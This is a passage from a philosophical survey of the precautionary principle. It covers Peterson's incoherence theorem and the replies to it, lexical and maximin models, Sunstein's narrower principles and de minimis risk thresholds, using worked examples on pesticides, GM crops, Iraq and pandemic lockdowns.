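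The change from "exactly" to "at least" answers an objection by Steel. He imagined an official who can only sort outcomes into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and evidence into a few grades from "strong" to "merely possible". This official cannot say which increase in the credibility of a catastrophe would exactly cancel a given benefit, but can still be sure that some enormous benefit is worth some slight increase.

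The proof uses only comparisons of likelihood, but percentages make it easier to follow. Suppose a country is deciding how heavily to use a pesticide that might cause an ecological catastrophe. Under its precautionary rule, no benefit can justify raising the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, but a large enough harvest can justify raising it by 0.4 points.

| Use of the pesticide | Probability of catastrophe | Compared with the option before | Compared with light use |
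|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.0 percent | | |
| Moderate | 1.4 percent | At least as good, because the larger harvest repays 0.4 points | 0.4 points riskier, not decisive |
| Heavy | 1.8 percent | At least as good, for the same reason | 0.8 points riskier, not decisive |
| Very heavy | 2.2 percent | At least as good, for the same reason | 1.2 points riskier, so light use is better |

Each option is at least as good as the one before it. If preferences are transitive, very heavy use must then be at least as good as light use, but the rule ranks light use above very heavy use.

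A traditional argument for transitivity is that people with intransitive preferences can lose money for nothing. If each larger harvest is worth slightly more than the added risk, officials would pay a small fee to move from light use to moderate, another to move to heavy, and a third to move to very heavy. They would then pay to return to light use, because the rule ranks it above very heavy use. They would be back where they started with less money, and could repeat the cycle.

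Changing the numbers does not help, because if a rise of 0.4 points were decisive, four steps of 0.1 would produce the same conflict. A defender could say that the increases worth accepting get smaller as the total grows, perhaps 0.4 points, then 0.2, then 0.1, so that they never add up to a full point. That avoids the conflict but sets a ceiling on the total risk, which raises a separate problem.

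A defender who keeps the minimal rule can give up transitivity, which a few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, have questioned but most consider essential. Alternatively, the defender can hold that no benefit, however large, can make up for a non-negligible rise in the risk of catastrophe.

### One limit, two policies

A ceiling sets a fixed limit on each option's risk, regardless of how much riskier one option is than another. With a limit of 2 percent, the country in the example could rank light, moderate and heavy use by their overall merits and put very heavy use last, so its preferences would be transitive.

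However, Stefánsson proves that a rule of this kind violates a condition he calls sub-alternative dominance. Under this condition, if one option is at least as good as another in each of its parts, it is also at least as good as a whole. For example, it would be odd for someone who prefers Boston to Miami in every season to prefer Miami overall. The condition does not apply when the parts affect each other. Someone might reasonably enjoy a few drinks on any given evening but not want to drink every evening, because the harm builds up.

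Now suppose the limit is one percent and farmers want to use two new pesticides that do not react with each other. Each would add 0.6 percentage points to a risk that is otherwise zero. Either pesticide alone keeps the risk under the limit, and its benefits are worth the risk, so the regulator should approve it. But using both brings the risk to about 1.2 percent, so the regulator should refuse the pair.

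The regulator therefore cannot judge the two pesticides separately. If it handles applications as they arrive, it will approve the first and refuse the second, even if the two are equally useful and equally dangerous. To avoid this, Stefánsson says, it would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever ask to use. A government could likewise do enough to prevent catastrophes in each part of the economy but not enough in the economy as a whole. The one percent doctrine had a similar fault in the example of the hundred suspects. A rule that compares benefits with expected losses avoids this problem in simple cases, because if each pesticide is worth its risk, so are the two together.

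Giving up sub-alternative dominance is easier to defend than giving up transitivity. Stefánsson concedes that coherence may not require it, and in later work he notes that many other decision rules have the same difficulty when small harms add up to a large one. A regulator could divide the one percent among the applicants it expects, but it would have to guess how many will apply, and Stefánsson doubts that a limit that varies from case to case can be both useful and principled.

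A bare limit on the probability of catastrophe also does not distinguish a 2 percent chance from a 50 percent chance, because both exceed the limit. An official whose options all exceed it would need a further rule to choose among them.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections and Peterson's reply

Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but disputes his premises. He first argues that nobody can compare the outcomes of two acts without a list of the possible outcomes. Many writers think precaution matters most when that list is incomplete. If he is right, the theorem does not apply to those cases.

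Peterson replied that the theorem assumes only that someone with more information could rank the outcomes, not that the decision-maker knows anything in particular. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepted this for likelihoods but not for values, because some outcomes may remain incomparable however much people learn.

Stefánsson grants that his theorems do not apply when officials cannot compare likelihoods at all, but he thinks officials are almost never in that position. For instance, a government considering whether to reflect sunlight away from the Earth has no reliable model of everything that might happen, but it may still have good reason to believe that doing so would make catastrophic warming less likely and some unforeseen harm more likely. Defenders of the principle could apply it only in cases of complete ignorance, but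 they would then give up most of its ordinary uses.

The dispute about the Archimedes condition matters more. According to Boyer-Kassem, people call an outcome fatal because it is so bad that even enormous benefits cannot make up for it. He argues that the condition denies the idea behind precaution, because it requires that benefits can make up for some added risk of a fatal outcome. He also objects to the assumption that all values are comparable, since it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another.

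Peterson conceded that the intuition behind Archimedes "is at odds with the precautionary principle". Given this concession, Boyer-Kassem argues that the theorem shows only that precaution conflicts with an assumption its supporters never accepted. He finds the theorem useful for describing where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, but thinks that whether to accept Archimedes is a question about values that logic cannot settle.

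He is right about the logic, but many supporters of precaution cannot use this defence. Stefánsson points out that they usually deny being absolutists and say they accept some trade-offs. Steel is one of them. Incomparable values do not rule out trade-offs either. Even if nobody can say whether a life with a little more freedom is better or worse than one with a little more pleasure, a life with a great deal of pleasure and modest freedom may be at least as good as one with very little pleasure and only slightly more freedom. Similarly, some gains could outweigh some risks of catastrophe even if there is no exact exchange rate between them.

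Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's minimal rule compares acts only by their most likely fatal outcomes. He imagines two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. The first method kills the repair team if one valve fails, which has a 4 percent chance. The second kills them if any one of five devices explodes, and each explosion has a separate 2 percent chance. The second method is more dangerous, with a total risk of 10 percent. But if a difference of one percentage point is decisive, Peterson's rule ranks the second method higher, because its most likely fatal event has a probability of only 2 percent. If an engineer lists the five explosions as a single event, the rule ranks the first method higher.

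Peterson answered that the second description is better and that other decision theories also depend on how people describe a problem. Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson had not explained why the second description is better. The example counts against the rule as Peterson worded it, but it is a weak objection to later theorems, which consider only options with a single catastrophic outcome. A general principle that gives bad advice in those simple cases is flawed even if other cases are more complicated.

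In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) maintained that he could answer each objection. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, his own version of precaution is a rule for forming beliefs. He bases it partly on a preference for false alarms over misses and partly on an "ecumenical principle" that officials should consider the views of all experts. Defenders who accept this version give up the principle as a guide to action.

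### Options that nobody can rank

Peterson had suggested extending his theorem to outcomes that nobody can compare. Boyer-Kassem doubted this was possible, because the Archimedes and total order conditions would both need rewriting. Rush Stewart, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, extended the theorem in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

Stewart asks which options are acceptable when someone has to choose from a given set, rather than which of two options is better. Two options may both be acceptable because they are equally good, or because nobody can compare them, as when a hospital can save either an eighty-year-old or a ten-year-old. He also allows for deep uncertainty, in which people cannot even judge which of two events is more likely.

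His main theorem is that two conditions contradict each other, even if we don't assume transitivity, dominance or a complete ranking. The first, a version of minimal precaution, applies to two options that each have one catastrophic outcome, where neither outcome is preferable to the other and neither is negligibly unlikely. If one option's chance of catastrophe is sufficiently greater, that option is unacceptable. The second condition is that in at least one pair of options, the riskier one is acceptable.

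The theorem is very general because its second condition requires little more than that the rule has an exception. Stewart acknowledges that this condition hardly resembles Archimedes any longer, and that his result confirms Boyer-Kassem's suspicion of a direct conflict. Whether the theorem counts against the rule therefore depends on whether someone can name an exception. Most people could think of benefits that justify a somewhat greater risk of a ten-person repair team dying. They would find it much harder to think of benefits that justify a greater risk of humanity ending, so the rule is easier to defend in that case.

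The theorem also makes it harder to defend precaution by saying that lives and money are incomparable. If two options are incomparable, neither is worse than the other, so it would be natural to call both acceptable. But minimal precaution forbids the riskier one. To support the rule, a defender has to compare lives and money by claiming that avoiding catastrophe outranks money.

Stewart also strengthens Peterson's first theorem, which concerns a stricter rule under which an act with a higher chance of a fatal outcome is always worse, and two acts with the same chance are equally good. Suppose two dams each have a 3 percent chance of a deadly collapse. The first has a 2 percent chance of killing 10,000 people and a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000. The second has a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 and a 2 percent chance of killing 1,000. Under the rule, the dams are equally good, although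 the second is plainly safer. This theorem is a weak objection to the rule, because a defender can drop the part about ties and keep the rest.

### Putting catastrophe first

The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, later joined by Steel, accept that precaution conflicts with the Archimedean axiom, and they give up the axiom. Their model uses what decision theorists call a lexical ordering, in which avoiding catastrophe takes priority over all ordinary goods. Ordinary goods matter only when the options are tied on catastrophe, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters are the same.

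Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the simplest version. Every outcome has two scores. The first, *u*<sub>1</sub>, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The second, *u*<sub>2</sub>, measures ordinary costs and benefits. For each option, the decision-maker works out the expected value of each score, *EU*<sub>1</sub> and *EU*<sub>2</sub>, and chooses B over A if

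*EU*<sub>1</sub>(B) > *EU*<sub>1</sub>(A), or if *EU*<sub>1</sub>(B) = *EU*<sub>1</sub>(A) and *EU*<sub>2</sub>(B) > *EU*<sub>2</sub>(A).

Since *EU*<sub>1</sub> is minus the probability of catastrophe, the rule is to choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and use ordinary benefits to break ties.

This resolves both numerical examples. The rule ranks light use of the pesticide above moderate use, moderate above heavy, and heavy above very heavy, so there is no cycle. The regulator with two new pesticides refuses each one alone and both together. The rule satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, under which no outcome is so bad that people should refuse every gamble that might lead to it. People who drive to a restaurant accept a small chance of death for a good dinner, and continuity requires them to be similarly willing to risk any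 catastrophe if the chance is small enough.

Bartha and DesRoches defend the model mainly because it accurately describes how people reason about precautions in actual cases. They also give two practical reasons. Officials often have to act when they cannot estimate the probabilities and values well enough to calculate an expected utility, and the choices they actually face may offer no benefit large enough to justify the risk, even if one is imaginable. Steel and Bartha add that the model may be a good enough approximation to produce better decisions than a theory that requires precise probabilities.

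In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), Steel and Bartha also extend the model to answer the complaint that precaution gives no help with dividing resources between several possible catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the aim is to minimise the expected number of them. A government that could cut either the probability of one from 3 percent to 1 percent or the probability of another from 10 percent to 9 percent should choose the first, because that would prevent twice as many catastrophes on average. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) generalise the model further to include ethical catastrophes. They have in mind cases such as excluding men who have sex with men from blood donation, which officials have justified as a precaution against HIV.

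### One more patient

Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no gain in welfare could outweigh even the smallest chance of a public health catastrophe. But his main argument is about the line between catastrophes and lesser harms.

Suppose that early in the Covid-19 pandemic a government regards 10,000 patients needing intensive care as catastrophic. Its health advisers agree that there will be at most 9,999 without a lockdown, and it decides against one to avoid the economic damage. Then another adviser, who likes to be controversial, predicts 10,000. Nobody trusts him much, but there is some chance that he is right. The lexical rule now requires a lockdown, however much damage it would do.

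For society as a whole, the difference between 9,999 patients and 10,000 is trivial, but it has settled the decision. Even if the country had exactly 9,999 intensive care beds, as a defender might say, only one patient would go without, and the average patient's chance of being that person would be one in 10,000. The problem is worse for officials who also follow Peterson's ecumenical principle, because they have to listen to every expert and the least credible one can then decide the policy.

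Making the line vague would ensure that a single extra patient never turns a tolerable outcome into a catastrophe, but the government's choices would then form the kind of cycle that the model was supposed to prevent. Starting from 5,000 patients, which is clearly tolerable, the government should accept one more for a large enough economic gain, then another, and so on up to 15,000, which is clearly catastrophic. But the lexical rule ranks 5,000 patients above 15,000 whatever the gain, so the government should then choose to return to 5,000.

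A defender could answer that at some point in the sequence it becomes indeterminate whether the extra patient is worth accepting. If officials may then choose either option, they can still choose in a cycle. If they may choose neither, they are paralysed. Stefánsson concludes that supporters of the lexical model must accept cycles, paralysis, or trivial differences that decide everything.

The problem arises even for human extinction. Although there is a sharp line between extinction and survival, the probability of extinction comes in degrees. Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics such as the biochemist Otto Rössler argued that it might create a black hole that would end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, since nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead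 but could not have been entirely certain that the critics were wrong. If their arguments raised the estimated risk at all, the lexical rule required CERN to abandon the collider, however valuable the research.

Leaving the collider switched off might also carry some remote risk of extinction, but the rule would still require the option with the lower risk, however small the difference. Almost any public decision probably changes the chance of extinction slightly, so exact ties would be rare and ordinary costs and benefits would hardly ever count. Supporters could tell officials to ignore risks below some tiny probability, but a second dissenting professor might raise the estimate just above that threshold, and a vague threshold would allow cycles again.

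These objections apply more to the lexical rule as an account of what matters than to its use as a rule of thumb. The lockdown example requires a forecast accurate to a single patient, which no real adviser can provide. Stefánsson accepts that officials with little time and poor information might do better with the lexical rule than with calculations based on guesses. But officials still have to decide when to use the rule of thumb, which requires judging whether the benefits on offer are small enough to ignore.

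### Trade-offs first, precaution second

Stewart describes a rule that reverses the order of the two kinds of reasoning. When experts disagree about the probabilities, officials first keep only the options with the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate. They then compare the remaining options by their lowest expected value on any reasonable estimate, and choose the option for which this is highest. Decision theorists call the first step E-admissibility and the second Γ-maximin.

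Suppose a country can build a large reactor, a small one or none. A catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Experts put its probability between 0.1 and 3 percent for the large reactor and a tenth of that for the small one.

| Option | Benefit | Expected value, most optimistic estimate | Expected value, most pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor | 20 | 19 | −10 |
| Small reactor | 5 | 4.9 | 2 |
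| No reactor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The large reactor is best if the optimists are right, and the small one is best if the pessimists are. Building nothing is never best, so the first step removes it. The second step selects the small reactor, because its worst expected value is 2 and the large reactor's is −10. The lexical rule would instead select building nothing, the only option with no chance of catastrophe.

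A defender who adopts Stewart's order keeps some precaution but no longer puts avoiding catastrophe first. If experts knew that the probability for the large reactor was exactly 1 percent, its expected value would be 10 and the small reactor's would be 4, so the country would build the large one. Precaution would affect the choice only when reasonable estimates pointed to different options.

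## Narrower rules meant to survive the objections

Several writers have tried to defend precaution by limiting when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner made the best-known attempt in 2006, with a restricted form of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He illustrated the rule's appeal with two gambles. In the first, you either win $100 or get shot, and in the second, you win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would do well to choose the second.

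In other cases maximin leads to terrible choices. *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* (Clarke 2009) repeats an example from the economist John Harsanyi, in which someone must choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so maximin favours the dull job. Gardiner agrees that the dull job is the wrong choice, and he designed his conditions to exclude such cases.

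### Gardiner's four conditions

Gardiner took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to choose principles of justice, and added a fourth. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, maximin applies only when:

- nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are highly insecure;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
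- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The Chicago job fails the first two conditions, because airlines have long safety records and the better job matters a great deal to the person choosing. The second condition often decides whether maximin applies. Clarke discusses Sandin's example of a hiker who comes to a mountain stream and worries that a dead reindeer upstream has poisoned the water. A hiker with a full bottle gains almost nothing by drinking and should walk on. But a hiker who has run out of water on a hot day has a lot to gain, so maximin no longer applies.

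Gardiner's rule compares options and picks one, so it cannot forbid all of them as the strong principle can. Clarke counts this as a clear advantage, though officials may still be unable to decide if they cannot agree which of two worst cases is worse, such as extreme warming or extreme famine. His main complaint is that the rule applies far less often than supporters of precaution want. His test case is genetically modified (GM) crops, which their supporters say could give the whole world a secure food supply, a benefit most people care about.

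Gardiner answers that opponents of GM crops doubt the crops would bring food security and think other methods could. He sees this as a dispute about whether the second condition holds. Clarke finds that implausible, since people who argue about the best route to food security obviously care about it. But Gardiner has a better case than Clarke allows, because the condition concerns the gains from one option over another, and someone who cares deeply about food security can still think GM crops would add little to it. The main difficulty is that officials then have to estimate how much the crops would add, which is as contested as the danger.

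The answer also depends on the circumstances. A rich country with plenty of food may give up little by refusing a GM crop. But many people in Zambia were short of food in 2002, so the country had a great deal to lose by refusing GM maize, and Gardiner's rule could not have justified the refusal.

It could not have justified the invasion of Iraq either. Officials lacked reliable probabilities for an attack with Iraqi weapons, but avoiding the war would have spared tens of thousands of lives even on an optimistic forecast, which is not a minor gain. The invasion also did not guarantee an acceptable minimum, since it could have spread the weapons it was meant to remove.

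Critics also call the rule trivial, because hardly anyone needs a principle to see that a society should remove a possible catastrophe if it can do so at almost no cost. Steel adds that several decision rules which usually conflict with maximin agree with it in these easy cases, so the cases don't help us choose between the rules when precautions are expensive. Gardiner thinks climate change meets his conditions because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy. Sunstein replies that following maximin on climate would require enormous immediate spending, raise energy prices and probably increase poverty. Both could be right about the cost and still disagree about whether it counts as "little".

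Jonathan Aldred, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interprets the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This reading makes the rule less trivial, because the rule can demand real sacrifices. But it also brings back Stefánsson's problem of tiny differences deciding everything, since officials must draw a line between outcomes that gains can outweigh and those they cannot.

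### What counts as realistic

Without the fourth condition, that outcomes be realistic, maximin would let anyone win an argument by inventing a worse disaster. Yet Gardiner admits, according to Clarke, that he has no principled way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones. In the Iraq case, Bush's officials thought it realistic that Saddam would arm terrorists, while Jervis thought the danger too remote to justify the effort. Both sides could have accepted Gardiner's conditions and still disagreed. The second and third conditions ruled out the invasion, and the fourth contributed almost nothing to that result.

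The word "realistic" matters more when a precaution requires little sacrifice and the evidence is thin. In those cases it is in tension with the first condition, that probabilities are unavailable, because anyone who calls an outcome realistic must have some evidence for it and could use it to estimate at least a rough probability. The first condition therefore makes more sense if it means that probabilities are unreliable rather than completely absent.

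The philosophers Carter and Peterson have raised a puzzle about unreliable probabilities. Suppose a climate model gives a 10 percent chance that an ice sheet will collapse, and officials think the model is only 20 percent likely to be right. Multiplying the two figures gives 2 percent, so the less officials trust the model, the smaller the danger looks. Carter and Peterson think this is backwards, because a doubtful forecast seems to call for more caution.

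However, this multiplication is correct only if the chance of collapse is zero when the model is wrong. If the rest of the evidence suggests a 5 percent chance in that case, the total is 6 percent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5). Distrust of a model lowers the estimate only when the model is the main reason for worrying.

The philosopher David Resnik proposed a test that avoids probabilities. It calls for reasonable measures against serious and plausible threats, where scientists judge plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy and fit with existing knowledge. But Resnik allows that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible, so his test excludes very little. A stricter test would require a known mechanism and evidence that the conditions for it are developing. Global warming passes, because physicists understand how greenhouse gases trap heat and the gases are accumulating.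 The Iraqi threat had a conceivable mechanism, but by March 2003 inspectors were finding no weapons for Saddam to hand over.

Judgements about which threats are realistic can also go out of date. Sunstein notes that writers on maximin used to treat GM crops and nuclear power as standard examples of uncertain catastrophe, and that both examples now look badly dated. This is a good reason to make precautions temporary, though it doesn't show that the early worries were foolish.

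*There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a broader objection to Gardiner. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that together match people's intuitions better than his rule does and that cannot be ranked from weak to strong. If so, Gardiner has not found the core of precaution, though he may have found one kind of case in which maximin is reasonable.

### Paying to keep options open

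After criticising the strong principle, Sunstein proposed two narrower replacements, which he developed in *Worst-Case Scenarios*. One applies when a decision could cause irreversible harm and people expect to learn more about that harm. They should then be willing to pay something to keep their options open. Economists call the value of this flexibility option value.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to approve a GM crop that might crossbreed with wild plants and ruin them. If the crop is safe, it will bring 300 million dollars in benefits. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it will cause a net loss of 2 billion. Approving it now has an expected value of 70 million dollars (0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 2,000), so approval passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the country could instead run a trial that reliably shows whether the crop is harmful, though the delay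 would cut the benefits to 240 million. It would then approve the crop only if it was safe, for an expected value of 216 million (0.9 × 240), which is 146 million more than approving it now.

If officials could recall the crop at the first sign of trouble, the loss would be limited to 100 million. Approving it at once would then be worth 260 million (0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 100), and the trial would no longer be worth the delay. The danger is as likely as before, and the only difference is that officials now have a chance to correct a mistake.

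On this principle, the United States and Britain should have waited in March 2003, because a war cannot be undone and the inspectors were still producing new information. They would have had to pay to keep troops in the region so that they could still invade later. Blair's side could answer that if Saddam passed a weapon to terrorists during the delay, nobody could reverse that either. This is fair in principle, but it probably was unlikely to happen within a few more months while inspectors were in the country.

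Sunstein recognises that irreversible losses often lie on both sides. A power company that scraps its coal plants cannot recover the money it spent on them, but carbon dioxide is hard to remove once it is in the air. In Zambia, GM maize might have spread into local fields, but any deaths from starvation would also have been irreversible. Several neighbouring countries avoided both losses by accepting the maize milled into flour, which people could eat but not plant.

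The principle also needs a limit on what counts as "irreversible", since in a trivial sense every event is. It is most useful when choosing one option keeps the other available, as when running a trial of a crop leaves open the choice to approve it later. It is much less useful when every option destroys something, or when people would learn nothing by waiting.

### Catastrophes with unknown odds

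Sunstein's other replacement principle covers catastrophes and comes in several strengths. Under the mildest, officials should remember to count the expected loss from a very unlikely disaster, including the social and economic damage that follows the initial deaths. A stronger form adds a margin to the expected loss, much as homeowners pay more for insurance than they expect to lose. The strongest allows officials to eliminate the worst case when nobody can estimate its probability, but they must still consider the cost of doing so. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) report in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that writers increasingly defend precautionary principles restricted to possible catastrophes.

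Applied to Iraq, the principle would have required officials to take seriously both a biological attack, even an unlikely one, and the catastrophes that a war could cause. It gives no reason to choose war when inspections are available. For GM crops, it would once have supported testing for a disaster such as a widespread new toxin in food, but it gives little support for restricting varieties that people have eaten for decades.

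Sunstein returned to the strongest form in a later paper on cases without usable probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight. He thinks such cases are rarer than defenders of precaution suppose, because regulators can usually at least give a range of probabilities. But he counts the long-term danger from artificial intelligence as a possible exception. He asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and thinks nobody has a sound basis for an answer.

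Some economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that such uncertainty exists, because anyone who makes a choice acts as if the outcomes had probabilities. Sunstein replies that this shows only how people bet. Someone who chooses a ball from an urn of blue and green balls does not thereby learn how many there are of each. Other critics say that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein thinks this objection fails when there really are no probabilities. He accepts it when officials know that the probability lies within a low range, say between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, because maximin would ignore that knowledge.

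Sunstein's own reservation about maximin is that following it can mean giving up too much. He compares an option that could yield +10 or −5 with one that could yield +15 or −6. Maximin requires choosing the first, even though its best case is 5 lower and its worst case is only 1 better. He suggests that officials ask how much worse the worst case is and how much they would give up to avoid it. They can often answer these questions without knowing the probabilities.

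A break-even calculation makes his point more precise. If those are the only possible outcomes, and the bad one is equally likely under both options, the first option has the higher expected value only if the bad outcome is more than 83 percent likely. In another of Sunstein's examples, a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a ban has the higher expected value only if the loss is more than 99.5 percent likely. Officials who cannot state a probability may still be confident that it is not that high. However, the calculation requires a value for the worst case. If the worst case were human extinction, people would disagree about that value, and the probability needed to justify a ban could be tiny.

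Sunstein also imagines a society that faces twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with twenty lesser but still very bad dangers, some of them 90 percent likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for a harm that is almost certain.

On AI, Sunstein warns that eliminating every worst case would deprive society of extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. That is a serious problem for applying Gardiner's rule to AI, because its second condition requires those gains to matter little. Sunstein still sees a place for maximin, which he thinks works best when one option's worst case is far worse, neither option offers much larger gains, and following the rule sacrifices little. He also finds strong protective measures reasonable against real catastrophes of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait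 and learn. He offers no rule for the hardest cases because he thinks decision theory cannot supply one.

### Matching the response to the threat

Another way to restrain precaution is to allow it in many cases but limit what officials may do. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes this approach. CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, a summary on the EU's research information service, quotes the Commission's view that "the right answer may be not to act". If officials do act, their options range from a research project or a recommendation to a binding law.

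The European Commission wanted measures "proportionate to the chosen level of protection", although people often describe it as requiring a response in proportion to the evidence. It regarded the acceptable level of risk as a political choice, so a government that chooses a very high level of protection can defend a strict measure on quite thin evidence. The guideline forbids measures stricter than the chosen level requires.

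Other guidelines partly offset this freedom. Governments must treat similar risks alike, examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, and review the measure as new data arrive. They may require a producer to supply the missing evidence, but only case by case. The Commission saw these limits partly as a safeguard against protectionism disguised as precaution. For example, a country could not easily ban foreign GM maize while allowing a domestic crop with the same possible effects.

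The consistency requirement would also have weakened the case for invading Iraq, since the same governments did not propose to invade other states with dangerous weapons programmes. The duty to compare costs would have weakened it too, because Stern and Wiener found no sign that the Bush administration had systematically weighed the war's benefits, costs and risks. But a government could follow all the Commission's guidelines and still make a bad decision, because they do not specify how much benefit is enough.

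Steel ties proportionality more closely to the threat itself. He notes that lawyers usually explain it as a response that corresponds to the "perceived dimensions of the risks involved", which is too vague to answer the charge of incoherence. A regulator who replaces a ban with a mild restriction may still create a danger that triggers the principle again. His consistency test was meant to prevent this by ruling out any version of the principle that would also forbid the precaution it recommends.

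For Zambia, that test rules out any version that treats a plausible risk of serious harm as enough for a ban, because refusing food in a famine carries such a risk too. A version that required strong evidence of serious harm could have supported accepting the maize, since there was strong evidence that hungry people would die and little that the maize was dangerous. In a well-fed country, the test might permit a ban on growing the same crop. Steel's efficiency test would then favour buffer zones or a field trial if they gave the same protection more cheaply. His account therefore supports different decisions in the two countries under the same principle, which the strong version cannot do.

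### Risks small enough to ignore

All these rules need some way to deal with far-fetched dangers, usually a de minimis threshold below which officials may ignore a risk. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, gives an example of what can happen without one. A shopper is choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes some embassies, so driving there slightly raises the chance of hitting a diplomat's car, stopping the diplomat from reaching urgent peace talks and setting off a nuclear war. A nuclear war would be so bad that this absurd possibility could outweigh the prices in the shops and the length of the drive.

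Deciding where the threshold should be is much harder. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, review several proposals that Peterson had rejected. One is to ignore an artificial risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, but some natural risks, such as radon gas, are well worth reducing. Another is to ignore harms that scientists could never detect. Peterson answered this with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point, from baselines of zero, 1 percent and 10 percent. Investigators can identify the victims of the first substance but can't distinguish those of the last from the ordinary variation in deaths, even though each substance kills the same share of the people exposed to it.

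A fixed cutoff is simpler but arbitrary, since there is no good reason to ignore a risk of one in a million and act on one that is slightly higher. Peterson preferred a vague limit, and thought nobody doubted that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion was negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether even that risk is negligible depends on how many people bear it. In an imaginary population of 10<sup>20</sup>, a one-in-a-trillion risk to each person would kill about 100 million.

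Their main argument also works with a smaller population. Suppose a chemical gives each resident of 1,000 towns a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and each town has 10,000 people. Each town has a 1 percent chance of losing anyone, so its council may ignore the risk. Across all ten million people, the chemical will kill about ten, and the chance that it kills nobody is less than one in 20,000. If every council ignores the risk, together they ignore a practical certainty that someone will die.

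A national regulator could apply the threshold to all the towns at once. But the same problem arises with other chemicals and in later years. A thousand substances that each carry a one-in-a-million risk give a person a total risk of about one in a thousand. To apply the threshold properly, the regulator would have to foresee every substance that people will ever use. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the threshold either lets regulators ignore deaths that are sure to occur or requires knowledge that no official has.

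Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it, so their conclusion does not mean that every society must prevent all ten deaths. A regulator might examine the chemical, find that it saves far more people than it kills, and accept the risk. Under a threshold that lets officials ignore small risks completely, the regulator would never make that comparison.

They add a second objection to that kind of threshold. Suppose a town is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one causes cancer in children with an extremely rare condition. If the risk is below the threshold, officials must treat the paints as equally good, although the harmless one is plainly better. This violates dominance, the condition in decision theory that we should prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better.

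### Abnormal rather than improbable

Smith defends a different kind of threshold. He thinks people may ignore highly abnormal possibilities, meaning those that would need much more explanation than their absence would. The nuclear war on the way to the shops is abnormal because explaining it would take a long and peculiar story. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery is improbable but not abnormal, because it needs no special explanation.

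In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raised three objections to this view, and Smith answers each. The first was the dominance problem. Smith suggests that people should use the abnormal possibilities to break the tie when two options are equally good without them. The town would then choose the harmless paint.

The second objection is that people could ignore easily treatable diseases, such as early Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms or known tick bite may reasonably plan a holiday without considering Lyme disease, but a tick bite would make the disease less surprising and harder to ignore.

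The third objection concerns radon in building materials, where high levels are rare but dangerous. Smith answers that if a builder knows only that radon levels are low on average, a high level in one batch would need no special explanation, so the builder must not ignore the possibility. If careful tests had found no radioactivity, a high level would need special explanation, and the builder could ignore the possibility.

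Smith's approach seems to help with the case of the thousand towns. If scientists know that a chemical occasionally causes cancer, a single case needs no special explanation, so the councils aren't allowed to ignore the risk merely because it is small. But the approach is less reassuring for unprecedented disasters. Before anyone understood how chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, a hole in it would have needed a lot of explanation, so officials following Smith might have ignored the possibility. Smith also makes it optional to ignore abnormal risks. That is sensible for a shopper, but two officials could follow his theory and disagree about whether a possible catastrophe should count at all.

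### Thresholds in American regulation

American agencies use numerical thresholds despite these problems. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, collected many examples.

| Agency | Risk it measured | Threshold and consequence in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency, air pollution | Added lifetime cancer risk to the most exposed person | Above 1 in 1,000,000, consider tighter limits |
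| Environmental Protection Agency, inactive waste sites | Added lifetime cancer risk at the highest reasonable exposure | Below 1 in 1,000,000, no clean-up required |
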